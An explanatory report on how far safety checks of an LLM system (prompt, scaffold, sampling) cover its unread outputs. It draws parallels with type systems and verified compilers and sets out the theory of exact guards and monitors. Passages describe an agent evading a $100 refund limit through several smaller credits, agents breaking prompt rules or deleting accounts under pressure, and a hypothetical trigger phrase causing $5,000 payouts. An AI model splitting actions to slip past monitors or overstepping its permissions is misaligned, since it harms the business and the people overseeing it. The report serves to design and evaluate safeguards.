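# When safety checks on a prompt, scaffold or model carry over to every output

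## What is checked, and what is claimed about the outputs

A language model is a program that continues text, and companies rarely use one on its own. They add a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions before anything the user writes, and a scaffold, an ordinary program that builds the model's inputs, runs its tool calls and passes on the results. Before release, a developer usually checks the combined system by reading the prompt, running tests or trying to break it. The system may then produce millions of outputs that nobody reads. Calling those outputs safe is an inference from the earlier check, and how far it holds depends on what the check covered and exactly what is being claimed.

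In this report, the generator is what the developer checks, meaning the model together with its system prompt, scaffold and sampling settings. It includes all of these parts because each affects behaviour. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a testing framework from Singapore's government technology agency, cites findings that adding a component for retrieving documents or making small edits to the system prompt can make a model less safe. A test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence about the product built on it. An output is one reply or, where the model acts as an agent with tools, one complete run with all its actions. A property is the condition an output must meet to count as safe.

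### A refund assistant with two rules

For example, a shop might use a refund assistant that handles 10 million conversations a year. The assistant can look up orders, issue refunds and pass a case to an employee. The shop wants it to have two properties. Property A is that it never issues a refund above $100 without approval. Property B is that it never misleads a customer about their legal rights.

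A program can settle property A by reading the amount and the approval record of each refund, although the shop must take care over what counts as a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how a support agent can get round such a threshold with a series of smaller credits, or with a change to the customer's account that is worth money. Three credits of $60 each pass a check on single actions and leave the customer with $180. So property A has to be a condition on the total value paid out in a run, by whatever tool. (A customer who opens three separate conversations escapes even that, unless the scaffold keeps its tally per order.)

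Property B depends on meaning. "We can only offer store credit" may be correct for a customer who has changed their mind and false for one whose goods are faulty. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, the UK competition and consumer regulator, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. The agent must not mislead customers through what it says or leaves out, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

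Developers can put checking programs between the model and the customer. A guard inspects a finished output and blocks or passes it. A monitor inspects each action of a running agent and can stop the action before it takes effect. Both should be sound, meaning that whatever they pass really has the property being checked. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore also requires a guard to pass every acceptable output, and calls a guard that meets both requirements exact. The paper shows that a monitor can be exact for a rule that names forbidden actions, such as property A, provided it sees every action and can stop each one. For rules about meaning or effect, such as property B, the paper recommends writing down a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and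 a stated adversary.

### Why the prompt is not enough

At one minute per conversation, reading a year's output would take about 167,000 hours, the work of more than eighty full-time employees. The CMA asks for regular review by someone with suitable experience, and a shop can read a sample. It has to rely on what it has established about the generator for the conversations it doesn't read.

The system prompt is the easiest part to audit, because anyone can read it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) notes that a US executive order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat system prompts as something to govern. It reviews 287 papers, finds contradictory claims about what system prompts achieve, and concludes that regulating the text does not guarantee the behaviour. A later article, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*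 (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), warns that regulators who rely on prompts may end up certifying a developer's intent.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) measures the gap between the prompt of a deployed agent, meant to help people reflect, and what the agent did. The agent did fairly well on rules that can be checked by counting. It gave the scripted ending in 98% of sessions and kept to the two-sentence limit in 72% of replies. It did worse on rules about disposition. Under a firm instruction to hold back on validating users, it still validated them in 52% of its turns, compared with 84% under a milder wording in an earlier study (with different participants, so the wording may not explain the whole drop). Another instruction, present in only one of the two studies' prompts, made no difference. For the shop, the result on the sentence limit is perhaps the most worrying, because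 the agent broke even that plain rule in more than a quarter of replies.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call policies that exist only in prompts "probabilistic advice". They sell a product that enforces limits outside the model, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but their tests support it. In one test, a user claimed verbal approval from a manager and pressed an agent to delete accounts. When the agent could use every tool and was restricted only by hints in the tool descriptions, six models refused or escalated without deleting anything in 58% of 60 trials.

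### How an output comes about

"Probabilistic" is meant literally here. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a support agent has read "refund order please" and has four possible continuations: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which at $T=1$ give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A pseudo-random draw then picks one, so about one run in fifty begins with a denial. With the same prompt, the probability of a denial falls to roughly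 one in a thousand at $T=0.5$ and rises to about one in thirteen at $T=2$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a real model. Among replies sampled for one fixed prompt, none was harmful at temperature 0.7 and four were at temperature 1.0. Developers can also limit the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-p).

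The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, repeating until the reply is complete. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities at each step. The system prompt, the customer's messages and the results of tool calls are all part of the text, and they affect the reply by shifting the scores. An instruction in the prompt can make a token very improbable, but it does not remove the token from the vocabulary.

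An agent adds a second loop around the first. The scaffold parses the finished text as an action, such as a database query, carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A single different token can turn an order lookup into an escalation, and everything after that point differs too.

Amer and colleagues write the generator as a function $G(u, r)$, where $u$ is the input and $r$ stands for the random choices. Together, $u$ and $r$ determine the output. The notation is useful mainly because anyone using it has to say where a difference between two outputs came from.

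Customers write different messages, which changes $u$. The random draw can differ even for the same message, which changes $r$. The tools and their surroundings also vary. For example, an order database changes from Monday to Tuesday. For an agent, $u$ has to include that state, or the same $u$ and $r$ could give two different outputs.

The computers that run the model also add variation. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory its output is fixed, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services still give varying answers. The answers vary, Hydari and Iqbal explain, because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the consequences over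 60,000 runs of coding agents. One agent at temperature 0, run ten times on the same 500 tasks, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. It is simplest to count such effects as part of $r$, which therefore remains even at temperature 0.

The last source of variation is a change to $G$ itself. In 2025, as Neumann and colleagues recount, someone made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which began making false claims about a "white genocide" until xAI reversed the edit. After such an edit, the outputs come from a different, unchecked function. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) calls a generator "fixed" only if its weights, sampling procedure, system prompt and the distribution of prompts it receives all stay the same between the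 check and real use. The distribution of prompts is better kept separate from the generator, since only some claims depend on that distribution.

### Four claims

Let $U$ be the set of permitted inputs, and let $\mathrm{Safe}(y)$ mean that output $y$ has the property. For a fixed input $u$, let $p(u)$ be the probability, over the random choices $r$, that $G(u,r)$ lacks the property. This is an elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed input produces a given behaviour (here, a failure) when the model's reply is sampled once. A developer who says "the assistant is safe" could mean any of the following.

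| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal guarantee | Every output on every permitted input has the property | $\forall u \in U\ \forall r:\ \mathrm{Safe}(G(u,r))$ |
| Per-input guarantee | On every permitted input, the chance of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ | $\forall u \in U:\ p(u) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Rate guarantee | When inputs come from distribution $D$, failures occur at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$ | $\mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}[p(u)] \le \varepsilon$ |
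| Test record | The $n$ tested outputs had the property | $\forall i \le n:\ \mathrm{Safe}(G(u_i,r_i))$ |

A universal guarantee implies a per-input guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0$. A per-input guarantee implies a rate guarantee for every distribution over $U$, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A rate guarantee makes a clean test record likely but does not imply one, because a generator with a very low failure rate may still fail during a test. The test record comes last because it covers the fewest outputs, only those already produced.

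No claim in the table follows from one below it. Suppose the shop tests 10,000 conversations and finds no failure. The tests establish the value of $G$ only at those 10,000 pairs $(u_i, r_i)$. A generator that behaved well on exactly those pairs and misled the customer on all others would have the same record. Such a generator becomes implausible if we also assume that the tests were drawn at random from $D$, and we can then use statistics to infer a failure rate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

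Suppose the shop has a rate guarantee with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million. Suppose also that one conversation in a million contains a particular odd phrase, and that the assistant always responds to it by paying out $5,000 without approval. The rate guarantee holds, even though there is an input with $p(u) = 1$. In general, for an input with probability $D(u)$, a rate guarantee implies only that $p(u) \le \varepsilon / D(u)$, which is no restriction when $D(u) \le \varepsilon$.

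Suppose instead that the assistant has no such weak spot, and each input has a chance of exactly one in a million of causing a failure. The assistant meets the per-input guarantee but not the universal one, because for each $u$ some $r$ leads to a failure. Over 10 million conversations, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^7}$, or about 99.995%.

Both assistants make about ten mistakes in an average year, so counting failures would not tell them apart. They differ once customers try to cause a mistake. If the odd phrase that works on the first assistant reaches an online forum, everyone who types it gets $5,000 every time, whereas a fraudster facing the second assistant needs about a million attempts per success. Real models show the same pattern in a milder form. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one set, word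 problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and the errors were concentrated on particular questions. On the other, about the validity of logical arguments, the models were less consistent from one attempt at a question to the next.

It therefore helps to check which quantifiers a published guarantee contains. Nazeri and colleagues compute rigorous bounds on $p(u)$ for a single prompt, as does *BEAVER* (2025), a verification method that adds up the probabilities of possible replies. Each result holds for that prompt, whereas a per-input guarantee needs such a result for every $u$ in $U$, a set that Goh and colleagues call almost infinite. Lamb and colleagues provide a rate guarantee. Their certificates bound, with 95% confidence, how often a judge, a model that labels outputs as safe or unsafe, gives the wrong label over prompts and replies from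 one stated distribution. A universal guarantee would go much further than these results, but programmers have long had guarantees of that form for ordinary software, from type systems and verified compilers.

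## Type systems and verified compilers: one proof for every output

A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "list of names", for the kind of value that a piece of a program produces. A type checker examines the program before it runs and rejects combinations that make no sense, such as adding a number to a truth value. Here the program is the generator and each run is an output. If the type checker is sound, a program that passes never attempts an operation the types rule out, whatever input it receives.

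The theorem behind this guarantee goes back to Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), which proved that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Milner treated a program as a mathematical function, gave ill-behaved programs a special value called "wrong", and showed that no well-typed program has that value. According to *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024), researchers found this method hard to extend to richer languages, such as those with changeable memory or several processes running at once. Wright and Felleisen's *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (1994) instead treated a run as a series of small rewriting steps on the program's text. Robert Harper later simplified their argument into two theorems, progress and preservation, whose proofs fit in a few paragraphs for a small language.

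### A language with three rules

The language below is a cut-down version of one in *Types*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations. A program is a whole number, `true`, `false`, a sum `a + b`, or a choice `if c then a else b`, where `a`, `b` and `c` are themselves programs. Three rules assign types:

1. Every whole number has type Number, and `true` and `false` have type Boolean.
2. If `a` and `b` have type Number, then `a + b` has type Number.
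3. If `c` has type Boolean, and `a` and `b` have the same type T, then `if c then a else b` has type T.

The computer runs a program one step at a time. It replaces a sum of two whole numbers with the result, `if true then a else b` with `a`, and `if false then a else b` with `b`. If the parts of a sum are unfinished, it works on the left part and then the right. In an `if` expression, it works on the condition first. A program is finished when only a whole number, `true` or `false` remains. Some unfinished programs, such as `5 + true` and `if 42 then 0 else 1`, have no next step. These programs are stuck, which in a real language can mean a crash or a more serious failure.

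Progress is the theorem that every program with a type is either finished or able to take a step. Preservation is the theorem that if a program of type T takes a step, the result also has type T. Both proofs use induction over the typing rules. For each rule, we assume the theorem holds for the parts and show that it holds for the program built from them.

Progress can be proved one rule at a time. A program typed by rule 1 is already finished. For a sum, rule 2 requires both parts to have type Number, and by assumption each part is finished or can take a step. If either part can take a step, so can the sum. If both are finished, they must be whole numbers, because the only finished programs of type Number are whole numbers, and the computer can add them. For a choice, if the condition can take a step, so can the choice. Otherwise the condition is `true` or `false`, and the computer can pick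 a branch.

The proof of preservation works the same way. Programs typed by rule 1 take no steps. A step in a sum either changes one part, which keeps its type Number by assumption, or produces a whole number. A step inside the condition of a choice leaves the condition a Boolean. A step that picks a branch leaves a program of type T, because rule 3 requires both branches to have that type.

A well-typed program never gets stuck, however long it runs. By progress, it is either finished or can take a step. By preservation, the result of that step is also well typed, so progress applies again. The language contains infinitely many programs but has only three typing rules, so the proofs of progress and preservation need only six cases between them. A single check can also cover every input. If the programmer declares a placeholder `x` to be a Number, replacing it with any whole number leaves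 the program well typed, so `x + 1` needs to be checked only once.

The checker also rejects some harmless programs. `1 + (if true then 2 else false)` would run and give 3, but it breaks rule 3 because its branches have different types. A designer can relax the rules as long as the proofs still go through. An exercise in *Types* amounts to adding a rule that gives `if true then a else b` the type Number whenever `a` has it, whatever `b` is. Both theorems still hold, because the expression can only step to `a`. A designer could not safely add a rule giving `true` the type Number, because the checker would then accept `5 + true`.

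Type soundness also guarantees fairly little. It rules out `5 + true`, but not a program that computes 6 when it should compute 5. An ordinary type checker could ensure that the shop's refund amount is a number, but not that it is at most $100, although richer type systems, some of them built for agents, can express such limits. Timany and colleagues add that most "safe" languages have escape hatches, such as Rust's `unsafe` blocks, where programmers may do things the checker would otherwise forbid. The usual theorem doesn't apply to programs that use them. To address this, they return to Milner's older idea of judging code by its observable behaviour, which makes it possible to prove that a particular `unsafe` block is harmless.

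### Checking the definition or checking each use

Programmers often write one piece of code to work on many types of data. Milner's example is a function called `map`, which applies another function to every item in a list. With a function that measures length, it turns a list of words into a list of numbers, and with a square-root function, it turns a list of numbers into a list of their roots. Milner gives its type as

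$$((\alpha \to \beta) \times \alpha\ \text{list}) \to \beta\ \text{list}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for any types at all. The type checker works this out once, from the definition of `map`, and never needs to look inside the definition again.

Siek (2012), in *The C++0x "Concepts" Effort*, calls this modular type checking and explains how it can cover types that do not exist yet. While checking the definition, the checker treats $\alpha$ as different from every other type, so the code may do only what works for every type. Suppose a function accepts any $f$ of type $\alpha \to \alpha$ and applies it to the number 1. The checker rejects this definition because $\alpha$ might be a list of names.

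With C++ templates, by contrast, the compiler does most of its checking only after someone uses the template with a particular type and that type is filled in. Siek traces the design to macros, which paste text into a program, and says that it made templates very flexible but sacrificed modular checking. According to Gregor, Järvi and colleagues (2006), in *Concepts*, C++ libraries can therefore ship with bugs that no compiler has been able to detect, often because a template needs something from its types that the documentation doesn't mention. Trying to sort a linked list with the standard `sort` template produced more than two kilobytes of error messages, most of them about the inside of the library. The mistake was using `sort`, which has to jump around in the data, on a linked list, which allows only one step at a time.

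Carbon, an experimental programming language, offers both checked generics and templates. The glossary in Carbon's *Generics* says that once a checked generic has passed its check, producing a separate version of it for a particular type cannot make the program invalid, whereas for a template, producing that version is required and can fail.

If we think of generic code as a generator and its version for each type as an output, modular checking checks the generator, while C++ checks the outputs. C++ can do this because the compiler checks every version before the program runs, so a failed check only takes up a programmer's afternoon. A refund assistant produces its outputs during a conversation with a customer, so any check on them has to run live, and a failed check keeps the customer waiting.

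### Three routes to a trustworthy compiler

A compiler is a generator that translates a source program $S$ into machine code $C$, and $C$ should do what $S$ prescribes. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of the language C that comes with a machine-checked proof of this property. The proof concerns observable behaviour, which means whether a program finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, and everything it reads and writes. Let $S \approx C$ mean that if $S$ cannot go wrong, then neither can $C$, and every behaviour of $C$ is one that $S$ allows. The compiler may therefore pick any of the orders that the C standard permits for evaluating an expression.

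Leroy models a compiler as a function that returns either $\mathrm{OK}(C)$ or $\mathrm{Error}$. A verified compiler comes with a proof that

$$\forall S, C:\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx C$$

A compiler that always reports an error satisfies this formula, just as a guard that blocks everything is sound. Leroy relies on testing to show that the compiler succeeds on useful programs. The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines for Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. Only 14% of those lines define the compiler's algorithms, and 76% are proof. The work was manageable partly because CompCert translates in 14 passes, each of which could have its own proof. If one pass preserves meaning from $S$ to an intermediate program $I$, and the next from $I$ to $C$, then the two together preserve it from $S$ to $C$.

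Translation validation leaves the compiler unverified. After each translation, a second program, the validator, compares $S$ with $C$. What needs a proof is the validator:

$$\forall S, C:\quad \mathrm{Validate}(S, C) = \mathrm{true} \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx C$$

This gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. Define a new compiler, $\mathrm{Comp}'$, that first runs $\mathrm{Comp}$. If $\mathrm{Comp}$ reports an error, so does $\mathrm{Comp}'$. If $\mathrm{Comp}$ returns $C$, then $\mathrm{Comp}'$ runs the validator, returns $C$ if $\mathrm{Validate}(S, C)$ is true, and otherwise reports an error. So if $\mathrm{Comp}'(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C)$, then $\mathrm{Validate}(S, C)$ was true, and therefore $S \approx C$. This is the formula for a verified compiler, with $\mathrm{Comp}'$ in place of $\mathrm{Comp}$. The argument assumes nothing about $\mathrm{Comp}$, which could be full of bugs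 or choose its output at random.

A bad compiler still causes failed compilations, since $\mathrm{Comp}'$ reports an error whenever $\mathrm{Comp}$ makes a mistake, and sometimes when $\mathrm{Comp}$ was right. Whether two programs mean the same is undecidable, so no validator can settle every case, and a sound one must return "false" when it cannot. A developer can avoid these false alarms by checking something narrower. One of CompCert's passes assigns the program's temporary values to the processor's few registers or to slots in memory, and two values in use at the same time must not share a place. Good methods for finding such an assignment are hard to prove correct, so Leroy left that step unverified and proved a small checker correct instead. The checker tests three simple conditions on the assignment and gets every case right. If a condition fails, compilation stops.

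With proof-carrying code, the recipient of a program doesn't need to see its source at all. The compiler returns the machine code together with a proof $\pi$ that the code meets some specification, for example that it never touches memory belonging to other programs. The recipient runs a checker with the property

$$\forall C, \pi:\quad \mathrm{Check}(C, \pi) = \mathrm{true} \;\Rightarrow\; C \models \mathrm{Spec}$$

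where $C \models \mathrm{Spec}$ means that $C$ cannot go wrong and all its behaviours meet the specification. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, and the recipient need not trust whoever wrote the code or the compiler. The guarantee extends only to what the specification covers. Code can respect every memory boundary and still calculate the wrong tax.

All three routes end with a statement about a compiled program, and so about every run of it. The checker described in Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995) certifies only a single result, so the program may still be wrong on other inputs. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of the idea, uses sorting as an example. Verifying that a list is in order is easier than verifying that it contains the same numbers as the original, with none lost or repeated. So each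 time the sorting program runs, it also returns a new certificate, which lists the original position of each number. A short verified program can then confirm both properties in one pass over each list.

Some of these checkers use chance. Two networks of points and lines are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose an untrusted program reports that networks $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to $G$. If the report is true, a correct program's answer always shows which network was picked. If it is false, shuffled copies of $G$ and $H$ are indistinguishable, so the answer matches the pick only half the time. After 20 rounds, a false report passes with a probability of less than one in a million. This bound holds for every pair of networks, even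 one chosen by an adversary, because the only randomness is in the checker's own coin flips. It is therefore a per-input guarantee, in the terms of the earlier table.

### What testing found in compilers, verified and unverified

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, provided a way to test how much CompCert's proof helps in practice. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each finish by printing a number computed from their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version disagreed with the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. This comparison is fair only if the test program has a single correct meaning. Most of the work in Csmith went into ensuring this, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour.

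Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two big open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a five-line function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert also had silent errors. Six were in the front end, which translates the programmer's text into the first language the proof covers and had no proof of its own at the time. Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. The description left out a limit on the size of a number inside certain instructions, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor doesn't have, though the assembler, the next program in the chain, caught them. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no wrong code in CompCert's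 optimising passes, where all the other compilers had bugs. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error.

The silent errors were in code the theorem did not cover, and the impossible instructions came from one of its assumptions. The tests had gaps too, because Csmith didn't generate strings, recursion or floating-point arithmetic. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and reported in the blog post *Trust, But Verify* that neither had miscompiled any. Leroy replied that Csmith had still been a great help, because it found cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. The theorem permits such failures, since a verified compiler may always return $\mathrm{Error}$.

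Bugs have continued to turn up in parts of CompCert that the proof doesn't check. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination and Loop-Invariant Code Motion* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly, and two others whose formal description omitted the fact that they overwrite certain registers. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examine everything users must trust besides the proof and confirm that some of CompCert's past bugs could produce wrong code without warning. As a precaution, the developers of a control platform for nuclear plants, described in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that have no proof. Rocq rechecks the proof whenever someone builds the compiler from its source.

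### Four conditions, and how a language model fares

One proof can cover every output only if the property is precise, every construct has a defined meaning, the rules compose, and the checker can be trusted. A language model meets most of these conditions poorly, though to varying degrees.

"Never stuck" and "same observable behaviour" are precise enough to reason about line by line. The shop's property A, no refund above $100 without approval, can be made equally precise once the shop has decided what counts as a refund and keeps a tally for each order. Property B, never misleading a customer about their rights, has no such definition. The shop could substitute a checkable rule, such as requiring every reply about returns to include an approved sentence on faulty goods, but a reply could include that sentence and still mislead the customer in the next one.

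Whether the system has a defined meaning depends on which level we look at. The model's arithmetic is as well defined as that of any other program, apart from small variations between servers, but a proof about it would have to work through all the model's weights. The developer writes a system prompt, not the weights, and no rule fixes what "be careful with refunds" does to the output. Developers can only measure the effect, and the studies that Neumann and colleagues reviewed contradict each other. Every sentence of a system prompt is undefined by the standard of CompCert, whose guarantee lapses for a program that executes even one of C's undefined behaviours.

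In the toy language, composition means that the type of `a + b` follows from the types of `a` and `b`. Prompts have no similar rule. Two instructions that each work well alone may interfere with each other, and Goh and colleagues note that adding a document search to a safe model can make it less safe. Preservation also fails, because whether a reply has property B can change with every few words, so a step-by-step proof can't assume that the property holds from one step to the next. Suppose the assistant is replying to a customer with faulty goods and has written "We can only offer store credit". The reply is misleading if it stops there, but not if it continues with "if you have simply changed your mind".

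Trust in a proof assistant rests on its small core. In Coq, this is a short program that experts can read in full, and it rechecks every finished proof, however the proof was produced. Some trust always remains, though. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) describes a tool that checks automatically generated C code but relies on the Clang compiler to interpret it, so a bug in Clang could make the tool pass bad code. For property A, the shop can also have a small checker, a program that reads amounts and approvals. If the checker is sound and every refund has to pass it, the argument about $\mathrm{Comp}'$ applies however the model came to propose the refund, because that argument assumed nothing about the generator.

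For property B, only people and other models can check a reply's meaning, and neither comes with a proof that its judgments are correct. The certificates of Lamb and colleagues bound how often a judge model is wrong on average, so its approval of any one reply is evidence rather than proof. The shop might borrow from proof-carrying code and require the assistant to cite the legal provision behind each statement about returns. A short program could confirm that the provision exists and is quoted accurately, but not that it applies to this customer's broken kettle.

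## Why a freely sampling model gets no universal guarantee

The softmax formula alone rules out a universal guarantee for a model that samples from its whole vocabulary. The exponential $e^{z_i/T}$ is positive however low the score $z_i$, so every token has a positive probability at every step. Any reply that fits within the length limit can therefore follow any message, including a reply that misleads a customer about their rights.

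Suppose a customer wants to return a broken kettle, and a false reply about store credit is twelve tokens long. The model gives the first of these tokens a probability of one in a thousand, and each of the other eleven a probability of one half once the tokens before it have been sampled. The whole reply then has a probability of $0.001 \times 0.5^{11}$, or about one in two million. If all 10 million conversations in a year were like this one, the shop could expect about five such replies.

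Most forbidden replies are far less likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a temperature of 1, and scores that never fall more than 30 below the highest, every token has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/100{,}000$, about $9 \times 10^{-19}$, and every reply of 50 tokens has a probability of at least $10^{-902}$. That is enough to defeat a universal guarantee, but a reply that rare would never cost the shop anything. A developer can't tell from the positive-probability argument whether a forbidden reply is this rare or likely enough to cost the shop money.

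Real computers also depart from the formula. They round extremely small numbers to zero, and a pseudo-random generator that starts from a 64-bit seed can lead to at most $2^{64}$ different replies to one input, far fewer than the number of possible replies. A universal guarantee might therefore happen to hold for a particular machine, but nobody could establish it this way without knowing which reply every seed leads to.

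### Truncated sampling and changing inputs

Top-k and top-p sampling set some probabilities to exactly zero. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, looking up the order, escalating and asking for clarification have a combined probability of 98.1%. With top-p set to 95%, the sampler keeps those three and drops the denial, so the agent cannot begin with a denial after the example's text. At temperature 0, only the lookup remains.

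This rules out the denial for only one input. A different message shifts the scores, and the denial may then be among the tokens that survive. The developer would have to show that truncation removes every forbidden continuation for every permitted input. If a model will repeat any sentence on request, a customer can make it produce any string that fits, even at temperature 0. Truncation reduces the variation that comes from the random choices $r$, but not the variation that comes from the input $u$.

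### When a perfect guard exists

The model may produce a forbidden reply, so the shop might rely on a guard to catch it. Amer and colleagues prove when such a guard can be exact, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. They call a generator full if, for every finite string, some input and random choices make it output that string. A property is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly reports whether a given string has it. For a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if being forbidden is a decidable property.

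A program that decides the property can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a string $w$ is forbidden. We run the generator on every pair $(u, r)$ in a fixed order until one of them produces $w$. The search must end because the generator is full. We then give the guard $w$ and the input that produced it, and the guard correctly determines whether $w$ is forbidden. The search and the guard together form a program that decides the property.

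If the property is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the resulting program would decide the property. A sound guard for an undecidable property must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. These limits also apply when the guard is a language model, and a guard that makes random choices still has at least a 50% chance of error on some output.

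An algorithm can check any output for phrases on a banned list. But no algorithm can always tell whether a statement of arithmetic is false, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, or whether a program would ever take a harmful action. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a harmful action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unknown when Pérez-Acle wrote the paper in November 2026.

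For monitors, the theorem concerns sequences of actions. Once a sequence breaks the rule, it stays forbidden whatever follows, and the monitor has to stop the run just before the first violation. An exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide whether a finite sequence of actions is forbidden.

Property A (no refund above $100 without approval) passes this test once the shop has listed everything that counts as a refund. A monitor that keeps a running total allows the first of the three $60 credits and stops the second, which would bring the total to $120. If the assistant wrote a script that searched for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and paid out $5,000 if it found one, any guard reading the script would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the payment would ever happen. The monitor, like those in real systems, can wait for the payment request.

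A monitor has no such advantage with property B (never misleading a customer about their rights), because sending the misleading message is itself the violation. The monitor must judge the text before it goes out, which is the same task the guard has. But Amer and colleagues do not prove that a property like B is undecidable. Their closest result concerns an imaginary recipient who carries out any program in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they stress that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

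Property B also has to be defined as a set of strings before the theorem can apply to it. The strings would have to be whole conversations, because whether a reply is true depends on the customer's case. Conversations have a maximum length, so there are finitely many, and if the shop's lawyers managed to define the set, a table of verdicts would be an exact guard. For replies of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need $10^{2500}$ rows for each customer message. The practical obstacles to a perfect guard for B are therefore the missing definition and the size of the table, not undecidability.

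### Rice's theorem and the dispute about alignment

Rice's theorem concerns a check on the generator itself, before it produces anything. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, such as never producing a forbidden output.

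*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem with an adversarial program. Suppose a verifier $V$ could examine any program's code and correctly report whether all its outputs are acceptable. A programmer could then write a program $M'$ that runs $V$ on its own code and contradicts the result. If $V$ reports that all outputs are acceptable, $M'$ produces a forbidden one. Otherwise, $M'$ produces only acceptable outputs. $V$ is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier exists.

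In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that no algorithm can certify a sufficiently general AI system infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. The conclusion applies to systems that have unlimited memory and can rewrite their own code.

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but deny that it rules out a guarantee for the systems people build. A neural network performs a fixed number of operations at each step, so it always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all. An agent that runs in a loop until it decides to stop may never halt, but the same argument applies if a counter ends every run after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation, in which a judge program inspects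 each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. The argument for this method is the same as for translation validation and has the same gap for property B. They assume that the judge is correct and admit that defining it is the main difficulty.

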